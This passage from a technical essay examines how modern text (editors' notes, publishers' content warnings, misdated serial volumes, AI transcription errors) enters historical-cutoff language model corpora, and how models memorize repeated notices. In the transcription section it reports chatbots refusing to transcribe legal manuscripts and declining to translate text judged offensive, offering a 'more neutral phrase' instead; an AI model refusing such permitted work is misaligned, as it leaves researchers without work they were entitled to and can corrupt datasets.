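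Liu started from 14,934 books in two such collections, Daizhige and Kanripo, which sort their files by subject and give at most a dynasty. Liu set aside 245 books as modern critical editions, which held 42 million characters, nearly 3 percent of the text under consideration. Liu then cleaned the remaining books and searched the final 12,262 for signs of later editing that the cleaning rules had not used.

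The search found that one medical classic still has 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor, all opening with the same two characters. Circled footnote markers occur 4,359 times in 38 books, about half of them in one annotated copy of the *Zizhi tongjian*, a long chronicle. Two books have colophons (closing notes about a copy or its history) from 1914 and 1921. Another 15 colophons and prefaces are by Japanese copyists and editors who worked between 1841 and 1928. Most of these are in files from the Taishō canon, a Japanese edition of Buddhist texts from 1924–34. Liu also found eight mentions of Yu Yue, a scholar who died in 1907, in collation notes, where a modern editor records the differences between copies of a text.

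Punctuation affects the whole corpus. Older Chinese books often had little or none, and twentieth-century editors divided the texts into sentences and paragraphs. Where a sentence ends can change its meaning, so these divisions are partly interpretation, and a model learns them along with the words. Daizhige also distributes its texts in modern simplified characters, and Liu's automatic conversion to traditional ones made mistakes. In some 14,000 places where a writer introduced a quotation from a classic with the word for "says", the converted text has "cloud". Liu concludes that the 1840 cutoff applies to the wording of the texts but not to their orthography or punctuation.

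An editor's gloss may have influenced the output of an earlier version of the model. Liu had dated the books in its corpus by the first dynasty name in their opening lines, which let in a lot of late material. When Liu prompted it with the start of a sentence about the "fire-wheel carriage", a mid-nineteenth-century word for the train, it continued "what is now called a train". Editors explain obsolete words this way, but a late author could have written the phrase just as easily. Liu chose the example from fourteen prompts and did not trace the phrase to a source. The model trained on the cleaned corpus continued with an explanation that the name came from the force of fire.

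Liu has not measured how the surviving notes affect the final model. The effect may well be small, since four books that are probably entirely late make up only 0.05 percent of the corpus, but Liu has no total for the notes and prefaces.

### Three ages of apparatus

The effect of an added preface, note or content warning depends on its date. The addition may date from before the model's cutoff, from the last few decades, or from the long period in between.

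Prefaces and notes written before a corpus's cutoff date fall within its date limit. An 1850 preface to an Elizabethan play belongs in a corpus that ends in 1913, where it is good evidence of what someone in 1850 thought of the Elizabethans, but it would be too late for a corpus that ends in 1600. Liu mentions a small model of Chinese from before 1424 whose maker later found an eighteenth-century editorial layer in 19 percent of the documents. In *Edo-Cutoff LLM*, zary0 describes a model with an 1868 cutoff whose training data includes 3,943 texts from the same repository. An eighteenth-century note is acceptable in the 1868 model's data but about three centuries too late for the 1424 model's.

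Sometimes a note can't be dated precisely enough to tell whether it was written before a model's cutoff. China Daily (2026) describes a facsimile of a Ming encyclopedia in which a copyist of the Qing dynasty (1644–1911) wrote "Original missing character here" in the margin. For a model with an 1840 cutoff, that note could be period text or leakage.

Old prefaces and notes written after the cutoff are the most deceptive, because they sound old. Steele's introduction of 1922 discusses what "Ancient and medieval writers" thought about arithmetic, but nobody in 1500 considered themselves medieval, and English did not have the word until the nineteenth century. Steele also compares Roman counting boards with ones still in use in Russia, and thinks it very probable that someone in the tenth century inserted a passage on the abacus into a work by Boethius. A model of the world before 1543 that trained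 on this introduction would gain hindsight about its own period from some later scholarship.

A preface added to a later edition can also pass on later values. A translator in 1870 might call a medieval chronicler credulous, or apologise for a Roman poet's indecency. If a model with a 1543 cutoff then expressed the same attitude, a historian could easily take it for a medieval one, because the wording would be old-fashioned and wouldn't mention computers or world wars. Filters that accept or reject whole files tend to let such a preface through, since the rest of the file is genuine.

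Older prefaces and notes seldom sound like a chatbot, though. Victorian editors worried mainly about exposing their readers to sex and blasphemy. The Bowdlers had already published a Shakespeare in 1807 without the passages they thought unfit to read aloud to a family. But an editor of 1880 who shared an author's views on empire or race had no reason to warn anyone about them. Most publishers' notes that apologise for such views in a chatbot's cautious tone date from recent decades.

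### What recent content warnings contain

Editors, publishers and libraries use editorial disclaimers to distance themselves from a text or to warn readers about it. These notes are usually short and appear near the front of the book.

| Book | Publisher and year of the edition | Date of the attitudes | Treatment of the text | Advice or distancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kant's *Critiques* (1781–1790) | Wilder Publications, 2008 | "a product of its time" | Not mentioned | Parents might discuss changed views with their children |
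| Woolf, *To the Lighthouse* (1927) | Vintage US, 2023 | "reflects the attitudes of its time" | As first published | No endorsement intended |
| Mitchell, *Gone with the Wind* (1936) | Pan Macmillan, 2022 | Phrases "prevalent at the time" | Unchanged | Wording may be hurtful or harmful; no endorsement |
| Wodehouse, *Thank You, Jeeves* and *Right Ho, Jeeves* (1934) | Penguin Random House UK, 2022 | Published "in the 1930s" | Minimal edits | Readers may find the content outdated |
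| Fleming's James Bond novels (1953 on) | Ian Fleming Publications, 2023 | Offensive terms "were commonplace" | "A number of updates" | None |

Wilder's note on Kant is the oldest of these and probably sounds the most like a chatbot. Open Culture's *Publisher Places a Politically Correct Warning Label on Kant's Critiques* (2014) reproduces it from the title page. Wilder explains that the book does not reflect the values it would if it were written today, and suggests that parents talk to their children about how views on race, gender, sexuality and ethnicity have changed. The note contains nothing about Kant and would suit almost any old book. Commenters on the article report that Wilder put similar warnings on the US Constitution and the *Federalist Papers*.

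Vintage's note on Woolf is nearly as general. It gives the year 1927, but Slater objects in *Virginia Woolf doesn't need a trigger warning* that it mentions nothing specific in the novel. Slater adds that Vintage apparently put an almost identical warning on Hemingway's *The Sun Also Rises*. A publisher that reuses a note like this puts the same sentences in book after book, much as Google does with its notices.

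The longest of the five warnings is in Pan Macmillan's 2022 edition of *Gone with the Wind*. Literary Hub's *A new edition of Gone With the Wind comes with a warning* prints it in full. In the warning, Pan Macmillan objects to the novel's racist depictions and romanticising of slavery, among other things, but says it kept the text because changes would "undermine the authenticity of the original". The warning is followed by an essay in which the novelist Philippa Gregory attacks the book's racism at length. The edition therefore has two separate pieces of modern criticism in front of a 1936 novel, and a program that removed only the warning would leave the essay in place.

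Publishers who do change the text have to explain the change instead. The Spectator Australia's *The trouble with censoring Jeeves and Wooster* (2023) quotes the note in the two Jeeves novels, where Penguin Random House tells readers that it has sought to edit "minimally" the words it regards as unacceptable. In *Open Letter from Tom Weldon, CEO of Penguin Random House UK*, Weldon (2023) defends the edition and says that the company removed one racist word with the support of Wodehouse's estate. He describes the company's usual policy as "to explain rather than to edit", which means that most of its changes to classics are added explanatory notes.

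The Bond notice is a less reliable description of the book that contains it. According to 007 Magazine's *Ian Fleming Publications 70th Anniversary Paperbacks 2023*, every paperback in the series carries the notice, including the sentence about "a number of updates". But Ian Fleming Publications' *A Statement on the Changes to the New Editions* lists *Casino Royale* among the completely unaltered novels. If both are right, the *Casino Royale* paperback carries a notice of updates that it doesn't contain. In the altered novels, a model builder who deletes the notice leaves the new wording in the text under Fleming's name, with nothing to mark it.

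These publishers' notices sound like a chatbot because the publishers want to offer an old book to a general public without appearing to approve of everything in it. They therefore place the attitudes in the past, use "may" and "might", and deny any endorsement. A chatbot's developers have a similar worry about its answers. In the Bond notice, also quoted in The New Daily (2023), the publisher refers to "terms and attitudes which might be considered offensive by modern readers". A modern chatbot could use the same phrase about the literature of empire, though small differences in who is speaking, and about what, can help to tell the two apart.

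Most of these warnings have had little chance of reaching a historical model. Fleming's novels are later than every cutoff in use, and the Mitchell and Wodehouse novels would fit only the two latest Ranke-4B cutoffs, 1939 and 1946. The works by Kant, Woolf and Hemingway are old enough for talkie-1930, but wal.sh distinguishes between a work, which can be in the public domain, and its editions, which carry licences. Woolf's 1927 novel may be free to copy in the United States while Choi's 2023 introduction is not, so a builder who uses only library scans of old volumes would get neither the introduction nor the warning, but one who took the text from a recent commercial ebook and dated it 1927 would get both. No case of this has been documented in any historical model so far.

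## Misdated volumes and AI transcription as rival explanations

Besides the text that libraries and editors add to old books, misdated documents and AI transcription can also put modern wording into a base model. Sometimes the whole document is modern and has the wrong date in the catalogue. In other cases, the AI model that transcribed an old page may have introduced the wording. Like those additions, both kinds of text enter the corpus before pretraining, but they have no standard phrase or heading for a cleaning program to look for.

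### Serials dated by their first year

Librarians usually make a single catalogue record for a serial, such as a journal or annual report published in parts over many years. The main date in that record can be the year the first part appeared. The 1920 volume of a report that began in 1882 may therefore be dated 1882, and a program that keeps everything dated up to 1913 would then include it.

Luo and colleagues found this problem in the Harvard Library books, TypewriterLM's largest source, after the model answered questions about events later than its cutoff. They traced two of the answers to volumes of old serials and have not yet traced a third.

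| Event | Part of the model's answer | Serial with a possible source | Serial began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding of Czecho-Slovakia, 1918 | "was proclaimed a republic on November 27, 1918" | *Mineral Resources of the United States* | 1882 |
| US Civil Rights Act, 1964 | "abolished segregation in the USA and expanded freedom of choice" | *Journal of the House of Representatives of the United States* | 1789 |
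| Founding of the International Labour Organization, 1919 | "at a Conference of Nations held at Washington in 1919" | Not yet traced | – |

The passage in the mineral report lists the former Austrian provinces that made up the new republic and dates its declaration to 18 October 1918, though the usual date is 28 October. The model answered 27 November and wrote "Czechoslovakia" as one word, while the question and the passage both hyphenate it, so it did not simply repeat the passage. It may well have learned about the country from other late volumes too. Luo and colleagues call the passage only a "potential source", which seems right.

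The passage in the House *Journal* credits Martin Luther King Jr. and the civil rights movement with the 1964 act, the voting rights law that followed a year later, and the law against housing discrimination, which Congress passed in 1968. The volume is therefore at least 55 years too late for the corpus. The question mentioned segregation, but the model itself supplied the year. The first version of TypewriterLM gave this answer, and the second version does not exactly reproduce it.

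So late a volume is unexpected in a collection of public-domain books. *Institutional Books 1.0* (Zittrain et al., 2025) describes the release of 983,004 of the roughly 1.08 million Harvard volumes that Google had scanned, leaving out those that could not be identified as public domain. Because copyright lasts for decades, this filter also provides a rough check on the date of most books. But US federal government publications have no US copyright, however recent they are, and both of the traced serials are federal publications. TypewriterLM's training data also includes only books with an OCR score above 92, a test that cleanly printed modern volumes probably pass more easily than eighteenth-century ones. Neither explanation has direct evidence, but together they suggest that a search for misdated text could start with government serials.

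A misdated volume adds modern attitudes to the corpus as well as modern facts. The House passage praises the civil rights movement in ordinary official prose. If a model with a 1913 cutoff produced a similar sentence about racial prejudice, a reader might wrongly attribute it to a publisher's content warning or a chatbot's influence in post-training. Tools that strip added text would not help, because the passage is part of the original text. The builder has to correct the volume's date or drop it from the corpus.

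It is hard to tell how much text from after the cutoff got into TypewriterLM's corpus. By the lenient standard, the base model's output showed some knowledge of 0.4 percent of the events after the cutoff, or about five of 1,168. But it showed some knowledge of only 6.1 percent of the events before the cutoff, so, as with TimeCapsuleLLM, a low score on later events is weak evidence about what was in the corpus.

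### Other ways of dating a text

The Ranke-4B team's rule is to use the latest possible date, as Göttlich explained to a user who had found many wrong dates in Google Books. This would keep out some late volumes of serials. Suppose a serial's record gives the years 1882 and 1931. The rule would assign 1931 to every volume, so a model with a 1913 cutoff would exclude the 1920 volume but also lose about three decades of text from before the cutoff. This seems a sensible trade when the aim is a strict cutoff. The rule can't help when the record gives only 1882, because there is no later date to choose and nothing looks doubtful, so someone would have to check the year on the volume itself.

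Kocur used the Polish library Wolne Lektury's classification of books by literary epoch to keep later works out of Wieszcz-XIX. The usual text checks did not work well for this library, which modernises spelling and puts ISBNs in its closing notes. But an epoch, like a date of composition, applies to the original work and not to a translation, and it can be wrong for a late book by a writer classified under an earlier period. After training the models, Kocur read the library's records for the 2,714 documents that had passed and found 90 that were certainly too late. Most were translations still in copyright, which the library publishes under free licences. Another 11 were volumes of Proust in a Polish translation of the late 1930s, and even their French originals appeared after 1918.

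The Internet Archive's dates were no more reliable. Kocur found 13 scans from its lending collections, which hold modern editions, and none of them could be identified as modern from the date field.

### Transcription by vision-language models

Conventional OCR software mainly recognises the shapes of letters. A vision-language model, which is a language model that also accepts images, writes a transcript one token at a time. Each token depends on both the image and which words are likely, which the model has learned from mostly modern writing. This helps it read a faint word that conventional software would garble, but it may also replace an unusual word with a more familiar one, or fill a gap with text that was never there.

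Levine and colleagues found that AI transcription systems inserted modern facts into transcripts of old texts, and they are developing their own OCR system for historical print. They attribute talkie's answer about Roosevelt to imperfect filtering, but a fact that an AI system had inserted while transcribing a correctly dated book would look much the same in the model's output.

Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026) examined these errors more closely in *When Low CER is Not Enough*, testing conventional and vision-language systems on 175 pages from the archives of Uruguay's military dictatorship of 1973–1985. The best vision-language model had a median character error rate (roughly the share of characters it got wrong on a typical page) of 1.72 percent, compared with 5.74 percent for the best conventional system. But the vision-language model failed so badly on some pages that its mean error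 rate was slightly higher, at 11.17 percent against 10.23 percent.

Models whose instructions could be changed were told to keep the original spelling, invent nothing and mark unreadable text, but they did not reliably comply. The model with the best median score corrected the misspelling "avejas" (for *abejas*, bees) but left "permamentes" alone. Most of the vision-language models shown produced plausible words for a patch of the page with no readable text. The words differed from model to model, so they can't have come from the image. Some models added names to lists of people, and others replaced one person or country with another, usually where the original was legible.

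Gardella and colleagues illustrate these errors with examples but do not count them. Their documents are also too recent to show how much modern material would end up in a Victorian book. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026) describes a more controlled test in which researchers altered characters in English, Chinese and Korean texts and checked whether 15 systems copied the altered text exactly. Vision-language models, particularly general-purpose ones, tended to rewrite it into something more plausible, while conventional OCR hardly did so. Altering about 5 percent of the characters also increased errors in the rest of the text by up to 7.3 times. Old spelling may well have a similar effect, since a modern model would also assign it a low probability, but deliberate errors are only a proxy for it.

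Some researchers try to prevent this with forceful prompts. *Multimodal LLMs for OCR, OCR Post-Correction, and Named Entity Recognition* (Greif, Griesshaber and Greif, 2025) includes a prompt in capitals that orders the model not to guess, reconstruct or improve anything, and tells it "YOU ARE NOT A HISTORIAN". The Uruguayan results are a reason to check the transcripts even when using such prompts.

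### Correction by language models

A cheaper method is to keep the old OCR text and have a language model repair it, often without seeing the page. Kanerva, Ledins and colleagues (2025), in *OCR Error Post-Correction with LLMs in Historical Documents*, measured how far this modernises spelling. GPT-4o reduced character errors in English by 58.1 percent when the scoring ignored certain differences between historical and modern spelling, but by only 34.9 percent when it counted them. In Finnish, errors fell by 11.9 percent under the first scoring and rose by 10.1 percent under the second. Some apparent corrections had therefore replaced authentic old forms with modern ones.

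An AI transcription can have a low error rate even if it modernises the text. *ICDAR 2026 HIPE-OCRepair Competition on LLM-Assisted OCR Post-Correction for Historical Documents* (Ehrmann, Boros and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which the scoring ignored capitals and punctuation, and the reference texts did not preserve old letter forms such as the long s. The organisers chose these rules because they wanted searchable text, which is a reasonable goal for a library, but someone training a historical model also needs the original spelling.

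Even under these rules, correction could do harm. One team told the model Qwen3-8B to preserve historical spelling. On French newspapers, it improved many more passages than it damaged, but the overall error rate rose from 1.76 to 1.85 percent, so the damage must have been severe where it occurred. The winning team, from the National Library of France and the company Mistral, added an AI judge that flagged suspected inventions, omissions and overcorrections and made the system try again up to three times. The share of flagged corrections fell from 42 to 6 percent. The 6 percent is not a count of actual errors, because the judge's flags were not confirmed errors and it may have missed others.

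### Refusals and comments in place of a page

An AI transcriber can also return a message about the task. The team that used Qwen3-8B added a final step to remove the model's reasoning and any repeated parts of the prompt from its output. Without such a step, instructions about fixing broken words could end up in the text of a nineteenth-century newspaper article.

Models also sometimes refuse to transcribe. In *Democratizing the medieval English legal tradition*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried several general-purpose models on handwritten court cases. As of December 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to attempt a transcription, and GPT 5.1 refused the longer cases. When asked for only the first few lines, GPT 5.1 produced text unrelated to the manuscript. Gemini 3 Pro transcribed three cases acceptably, returned nothing for two and invented text for nine others. The prompt may have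 encouraged the invented text, because it requested a best guess for uncertain readings. The difficult handwriting probably caused the refusals, since legal records would not obviously trigger a content filter.

*On the Implications of Verbose LLM Outputs* (2024) includes cases where Claude 3.5 declined to translate text that it treated as copyrighted or offensive. In one case, it offered to translate "a different, more neutral phrase instead". Translation is a different task from transcription, and these models are old by now, but transcription could fail in the same way. Suppose a program sends every page of an 1890 novel to a chatbot and saves each reply as the text of that page. If the chatbot declines to copy a racist passage, the program will save its refusal as text from 1890.

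A model trained on that file would learn a chatbot's refusal in pretraining, before its makers had used any instruction data. If the base model later produced the refusal, someone might suspect that instruction data had been mixed into the corpus, but AI transcription could explain it equally well. No one has yet documented such a case in a historical model. AI transcription is also an unlikely explanation for text that an archive transcribed before chatbots became widely available in late 2022. Such text could still contain a publisher's disclaimer, but not a chatbot's refusal.

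The risk is likely to grow as archives replace their old transcripts. FineBooks, a project of the AI company Hugging Face and the research group EleutherAI, plans to retranscribe public-domain collections with leading AI models, starting with the Biodiversity Heritage Library, and publish the results as open datasets. The project warns on its test page, *Historical-text OCR*, that some models invent text on nearly empty pages. Old books have many such pages, including flyleaves with only a library stamp. A team that downloads such a dataset could get invented sentences without running an AI transcriber itself.

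*Lighthouse* (2026) describes a digital assistant for civil rights archives that takes the opposite approach. Its developers kept the existing OCR and made targeted corrections, because they would rather lose information than fabricate it. This is probably the safer choice for a historical model too, even though the garbled text makes training less efficient.

If a builder can trace a suspicious sentence to a file in the corpus, the best check is to compare it with the scanned page. If the sentence isn't printed there, the transcription or later processing must have added it. Otherwise, it comes from the original text, the editorial apparatus or a misdated volume.

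## How a base model learns and reproduces added text

The Project Gutenberg licence makes up less than 4 percent of the file for an 80,000-word novel, and a scanning watermark makes up far less. A base model can still learn either text word for word, because the same words appear in the same order in thousands of files, while the books themselves differ.

### Why repetition matters more than share

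Each training step raises the score of the token that came next in the text, in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave that token. The increase is largest when *p* is low and shrinks toward zero as *p* approaches 1.

In ordinary prose, training examples often push the model's predictions in different directions. After "she opened the", one novel has "door", another "letter" and a third "window". Each example raises the probability of one word at the expense of the others, and the probability of "door" settles near the share of cases in which it comes next. But in a corpus of Google's scans, "Google" follows nearly every "Digitized by", so nearly all the examples push the same way. The period prose adds no competing continuations because Victorian authors didn't write "digitized".

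Suppose a corpus has 5,000 files of 100,000 tokens each, and every file contains the same 20-token notice. The notice is only 0.02 percent of the text, but it appears 5,000 times in each pass through the corpus. If the model learns to give each token after the first a probability of 0.99, it will complete a notice it has begun without an error about 83 percent of the time. Training also usually takes more than one pass. Luo and colleagues made 2.59 passes for TypewriterLM, which would turn 5,000 occurrences into nearly 13,000.

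Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, tested how much a model learns from text that makes up a small share of its training data. They inserted passages, fictional biographies and test questions into a modern corpus of 100 billion tokens, with up to 256 copies of each. The insertions made up 0.08 percent of the tokens. An 8B-parameter model trained on 16 copies of a biography could supply a missing detail with nearly 100 percent accuracy if the prompt contained most of the rest.

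### How many copies a model needs

Carlini and colleagues had reported by 2023 that memorization grows log-linearly with the number of copies of a text and with the model's size, so each doubling of either adds a similar amount. *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) confirms both trends for models of about 0.1B to 6B parameters. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) reports a nearly log-linear effect of size in several model families.

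*Positional Fragility in LLMs* (Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues, 2025) reports the measurements closest to the case of old books. Xu and colleagues trained models from scratch on 83 billion tokens, 2 percent from Project Gutenberg books and the rest from educational web pages. Groups of 500 book passages, each 8,192 tokens long, appeared between 1 and 128 times in the training data. The researchers gave each model the opening of a passage and compared its continuation with the original. Substantial word-for-word recall began at about 64 copies in the 1B model, 32 in the 3B model and 16 in the 8B model. Given a 50-token prompt, the 8B model reproduced the next 8,000 tokens perfectly for 248 of the 500 passages that appeared 128 times.

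Notices that occur in thousands of files far exceed these thresholds. This may explain how even the small version 0.5 of TimeCapsuleLLM learned "Digitized by Google". Its 435 MB of training text would fill over 200,000 pages at 2,000 characters a page. If a tenth of those pages had the watermark, the phrase, which is only three words long, would have appeared more than 20,000 times in each pass through the text. The page size and the share of pages are guesses, but even a much lower share would leave hundreds or thousands of repetitions.

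Wei and colleagues suggest two ways to reduce memorization, and neither is likely to help much with notices. One is to train on a larger corpus. Their models memorized the inserted text less well when the corpus grew from 100 to 500 billion tokens while the number of copies stayed the same. With library scans, each added book contains another copy of the notice, so the notice's share of the corpus does not fall.

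The other way to reduce memorization is to put unwanted text early in training. When Wei and colleagues inserted their passages only in the first quarter of a 1B model's training, the finished model no longer had them memorized. Insertions in the last quarter left more memorized text than insertions spread over the whole run. In a well-shuffled corpus, notices recur until the end of training, so their memorization has no chance to fade. Hobbyists don't always shuffle, though. Constantin saw a model get worse when training reached the TimeCapsuleLLM files, so it was evidently being trained on its sources in blocks, and the last block has the most effect in such a run.

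Inexact copies of a text can also strengthen what a model learns from it. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) tested this by planting ten copies of a sequence in the training data and measuring how well a test could tell the sequence from text the model had never seen. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing, the test scored 0.90 with exact copies, 0.87 with 4 tokens replaced in each copy, and 0.68 with about a third of the tokens replaced. With a single exact copy, it scored 0.59. The badly garbled Google notice in haykgrigorian's dataset therefore probably still strengthens what the model learns from the clean ones.

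### Why removing duplicate documents misses it

Corpus builders usually delete duplicate documents before training. Kocur did this for the Polish corpus by splitting each document into overlapping five-word sequences and comparing the sets. The measure is the Jaccard similarity, the number of sequences two documents share divided by the number that occur in either:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

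A pair counts as duplicates if *J* is at least 0.8. Suppose two 80,000-word novels have no wording in common, but each file ends with the same 3,000-word licence. If each word starts one sequence, the files share about 3,000 sequences, and about 80,000 + 80,000 + 3,000 = 163,000 occur in at least one of them. *J* is then 3,000 / 163,000, or about 0.02. For *J* to reach 0.8, the licence would have to be 640,000 words long, eight times the length of each novel.

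A program would not even get as far as calculating this figure. Comparing every pair of 300,000 documents takes too long, so Kocur used a shortcut called MinHash, which reduces each document to 64 numbers in 8 groups of 8. The program considers a pair only if all the numbers in at least one group match, and the probability of that is

$$P = 1 - (1 - J^8)^8$$

At a similarity of 0.8, this gives 0.77. For the two novels, it gives about one in ten trillion.

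Very short works have the opposite problem. Two different speeches of 270 words, each with the licence attached, have a similarity of 3,000 / 3,540, or 0.85. The program would treat them as duplicates and delete one speech, but the licence would stay in the corpus with the other.

Page watermarks are harder still to catch this way. "Digitized by Google" has three words, so any five-word sequence that contains all of it also contains two words from the book. Those two words differ from page to page, so two novels with 300 watermarks each may not share a single five-word sequence that contains the full watermark. Kocur's search removed 418 documents, or 0.225 percent of the corpus by size, mostly repeated scans of the same book or newspaper issue, which the method is designed to find.

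A search for repeated passages instead of repeated documents would find a clean licence, but it is less reliable for text that OCR has damaged differently each time. In the mosaic-memory experiments, spreading the changed tokens evenly kept the identical stretches short. This made the copies harder for such a search to find, but the model still memorized the sequence.

Xu and colleagues also tested Goldfish loss, a training method that leaves about one token in 50 out of the loss calculation. It omits the same token whenever the preceding words are the same, so the model never learns to predict it there. This kept the 8B model's similarity score below 0.4 at 128 copies, while ordinary training gave more than 0.95 for most passages. The method could well work on a licence, but probably not on a watermark, because the words before a watermark change on every page.

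### Why notices should appear in particular places

A base model's output depends on the text that precedes it. If three in ten training files open with Google's front notice, the model should begin roughly three in ten new documents with it. It should almost never produce the notice in the middle of a chapter, because the notice doesn't appear there in the training files. Similarly, it should produce the Project Gutenberg licence after the end of a book. Prompts can make use of this, for example by giving the model only a title page.

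The watermark is an exception because printed pages often end mid-sentence, so in plain text "Digitized by Google" can interrupt a story anywhere. In a watermarked book, it would appear about once every 300 words if that is the length of a page. If a tenth of the corpus had the watermark and the model could not tell where pages ended, a 1,000-word story would have about a 28 percent chance of containing it. After the first appearance, the model would be more likely to produce it again, because a book with one watermark has hundreds. This may be why the watermark is the notice people have seen in a historical model's output. *TimeCapsule LLM* reports only that the phrase was still present in the outputs and does not give its position, so this explanation is a guess.

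Xu and colleagues found evidence that a passage's position in the training window affects how well a model recalls it. A window is a fixed-length stretch of tokens that the model trains on. In their main experiment, each repeated passage filled a window from its first token. In a second experiment, they replaced the first 4,000 tokens of each passage with random text from other books, so that only the later part was repeated. They compared 500-token continuations with the originals using Rouge-L, the length of the longest series of tokens that both texts have in the same order, as a share of the original's length. Unrelated passages score about 0.18.

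| Copies in training | 1B, repeated from the start | 8B, repeated from the start | 1B, repeated after 4,000 tokens | 8B, repeated after 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.181 | 0.185 | 0.178 | 0.176 |
| 8 | 0.183 | 0.191 | 0.180 | 0.179 |
| 64 | 0.522 | 0.888 | 0.182 | 0.184 |
| 128 | 0.744 | 0.965 | 0.181 | 0.181 |

Passages that came later in the window barely appeared in the output, but the 8B model had still learned a good deal about them. Its perplexity on them, roughly the number of tokens it was choosing between at each step, fell from 82 with one copy to 3.6 with 128. A historical model that never prints a licence may therefore still predict the licence's words very well, and measuring bits per byte could reveal this.

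It is unclear how far this result applies to a licence at the end of a novel. The licence also follows thousands of tokens of varying text, which should make it harder to recall. But it may occur in thousands of files, far more than the 256 copies Xu and colleagues tested, and it often comes just after a fixed end marker, which gives the model a cue that the experiment did not provide.

### How training windows blur the position

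Few books fit in one window. An 80,000-word novel is roughly 107,000 tokens, while TypewriterLM's windows hold 8,192 tokens and those of the Polish models hold 1,024. Many training programs join all the documents end to end and cut the result at regular intervals, regardless of where a book begins, so the notice at the front of a book can fall anywhere in a window. A 400-token notice would straddle a cut about 5 percent of the time with the longer windows and 39 percent with the shorter ones. The next window then starts partway through the notice, without the text that came before.

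A 3,000-word licence is about 4,000 tokens long. It usually fits in an 8,192-token window, often along with the last pages of the novel, so the model can learn that the licence follows the end of the novel. With 1,024-token windows, the licence completely fills two or three windows. Those windows contain none of the novel, so the model learns the licence as a separate text and links it less strongly to the end of a book.

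Joining files also puts unrelated texts next to each other. In a corpus of uncleaned Project Gutenberg files, the licence at the end of one book comes just before the header of the next. Luo and colleagues put one special token before each document and another after it, which lets the model learn where files begin and end. Without such tokens, a model can infer file boundaries only from the wording, and might start a new header after any sentence that sounds like an ending.

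However, a model can recall a passage without these tokens. When Xu and colleagues hid the opening token from a 1B model throughout training, its recall from the start of a passage hardly changed, so the first words were enough of a cue. Repeated text doesn't need a fixed position either. Models memorized the passages that Wei and colleagues inserted between documents at random points in the window. Cutting and joining files should therefore make it harder to predict where a notice will appear, without preventing the model from learning it.

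### Recall, recombination and tone

Added text could affect a historical model's output in three ways, and only the first has a clear documented case.

**Verbatim recall** means that the model reproduces a notice from its training data. The documented case is "Digitized by Google" in TimeCapsuleLLM's output. Such output can be rare after careful cleaning. Kocur searched 64 continuations from each of two Polish models for modern markers, including scanning notices, and found none from the 349M model and one from the 107M model. But 64 is a small sample, and a model that produced markers in 4 percent of its continuations would still produce none in about one such sample in fourteen.

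Developers may also be able to suppress a memorized notice without pretraining the model again. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) removed memorized sequences from finished models by intervening on a small set of influential parameters. However, they worked with the modern Pythia models, and a notice with thousands of copies might be harder to remove than the sequences they studied.

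**Recombination** means building a new notice from parts of old ones. A made-up example is "Digitized by the University of Oxford in 1851", which nobody ever printed. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024) describes how a model can learn a template and use it to produce a sequence that was not in its training data, such as an index of chapters. Larger models may do more of this. According to *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026), most of the text that researchers can extract word for word is statistically common wording, and the share that is truly memorized generally falls as models grow. Scanning credits seem well suited to recombination because their form is fixed while the names and dates change.

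There is no confirmed case of a historical model reproducing added text. The closest candidate is a phrase from Liu's earlier Chinese model, "what is now called a train", which reads like an editor's gloss but has no known source. Notices that a model has recombined would also be hard to find, because a search for known phrases could miss them and their date might fall within the period the model covers.

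**A wider shift of tone** would mean that editorial text changes how the model writes elsewhere. For instance, the model might comment more often on the prejudices of its time without repeating any publisher's words. This is conjecture for historical models, and the indirect evidence from modern ones is mixed. When Wei and colleagues trained models on many rewordings of the same biographies, the models could supply the facts in answer to new prompts, so they had learned more than a fixed string. But rewordings of test questions did not help the models answer the original questions. On one test, having seen examples in one format lowered a model's accuracy on the same examples in another format. Learning can stay closely tied to the form of the training text, so a model that learns a disclaimer from the front of a book may well reproduce it only at the front of books.

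These experiments concerned facts and test answers, and attitudes may behave differently. Luo and colleagues note that testing for attitudes means eliciting particular responses and judging them. If a model's tone does shift, the cause is more likely to be many editors making the same point in different words than one notice repeated thousands of times, since the model mostly learns that notice from identical copies. No historical corpus is known to contain so many modern disclaimers in such varied wording.

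## Removing added text before training, and what survives

Programs that remove added text from a corpus work on single lines, pages, or whole documents. The size of the unit largely determines what a program can find and how much period text it also deletes. A line filter can delete a watermark and keep the novel around it, but a single line is rarely enough to identify a modern preface. A document filter can use evidence from anywhere in a file, but it has to keep or reject the preface and the book together.

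| Unit | What the filter tests | What it removes | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line or paragraph | Length, share of letters, web addresses, stock phrases, repetition from page to page | That line or paragraph | Prefaces, notes and warnings in ordinary prose |
| Page | Resemblance to a title page, contents list, index and so on | A run of pages at the front or back | Footnotes, sidenotes and introductions that read like main text |
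| Document | Modern words, late years, spelling, sequences of words | The whole file | Short additions to long books |

### Lines and paragraphs

Kocur cleaned the Polish scans line by line as they arrived from the Internet Archive. The program cut scanning notices from the start of each file and deleted lines that contained a watermark, a web address or a page number. It also deleted any line of four or more words in which fewer than 55 percent of the words were made of letters.

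This cleaning removed 16.1 percent of the bytes in the files whose original download still exists. The test for letters accounts for 12.3 points of that, tidying spaces and line breaks for 3.5, and the rule for watermarks, web addresses and page numbers for 0.3. The cut at the head of the file removed a negligible amount. Most of the deleted material was therefore damaged text, tables and white space, and very little of it was added wording.

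For TypewriterLM, Luo and colleagues wrote rules for particular kinds of line:

- **Library marks.** They removed the stamps and notes that libraries had added to the scanned books.
- **Web debris.** They removed web addresses and HTML codes from every source.
- **Publishing and editorial lines.** They removed title-page lines with prices or publishers' addresses, and credits such as those for shorthand writers and editors in the Old Bailey court records.

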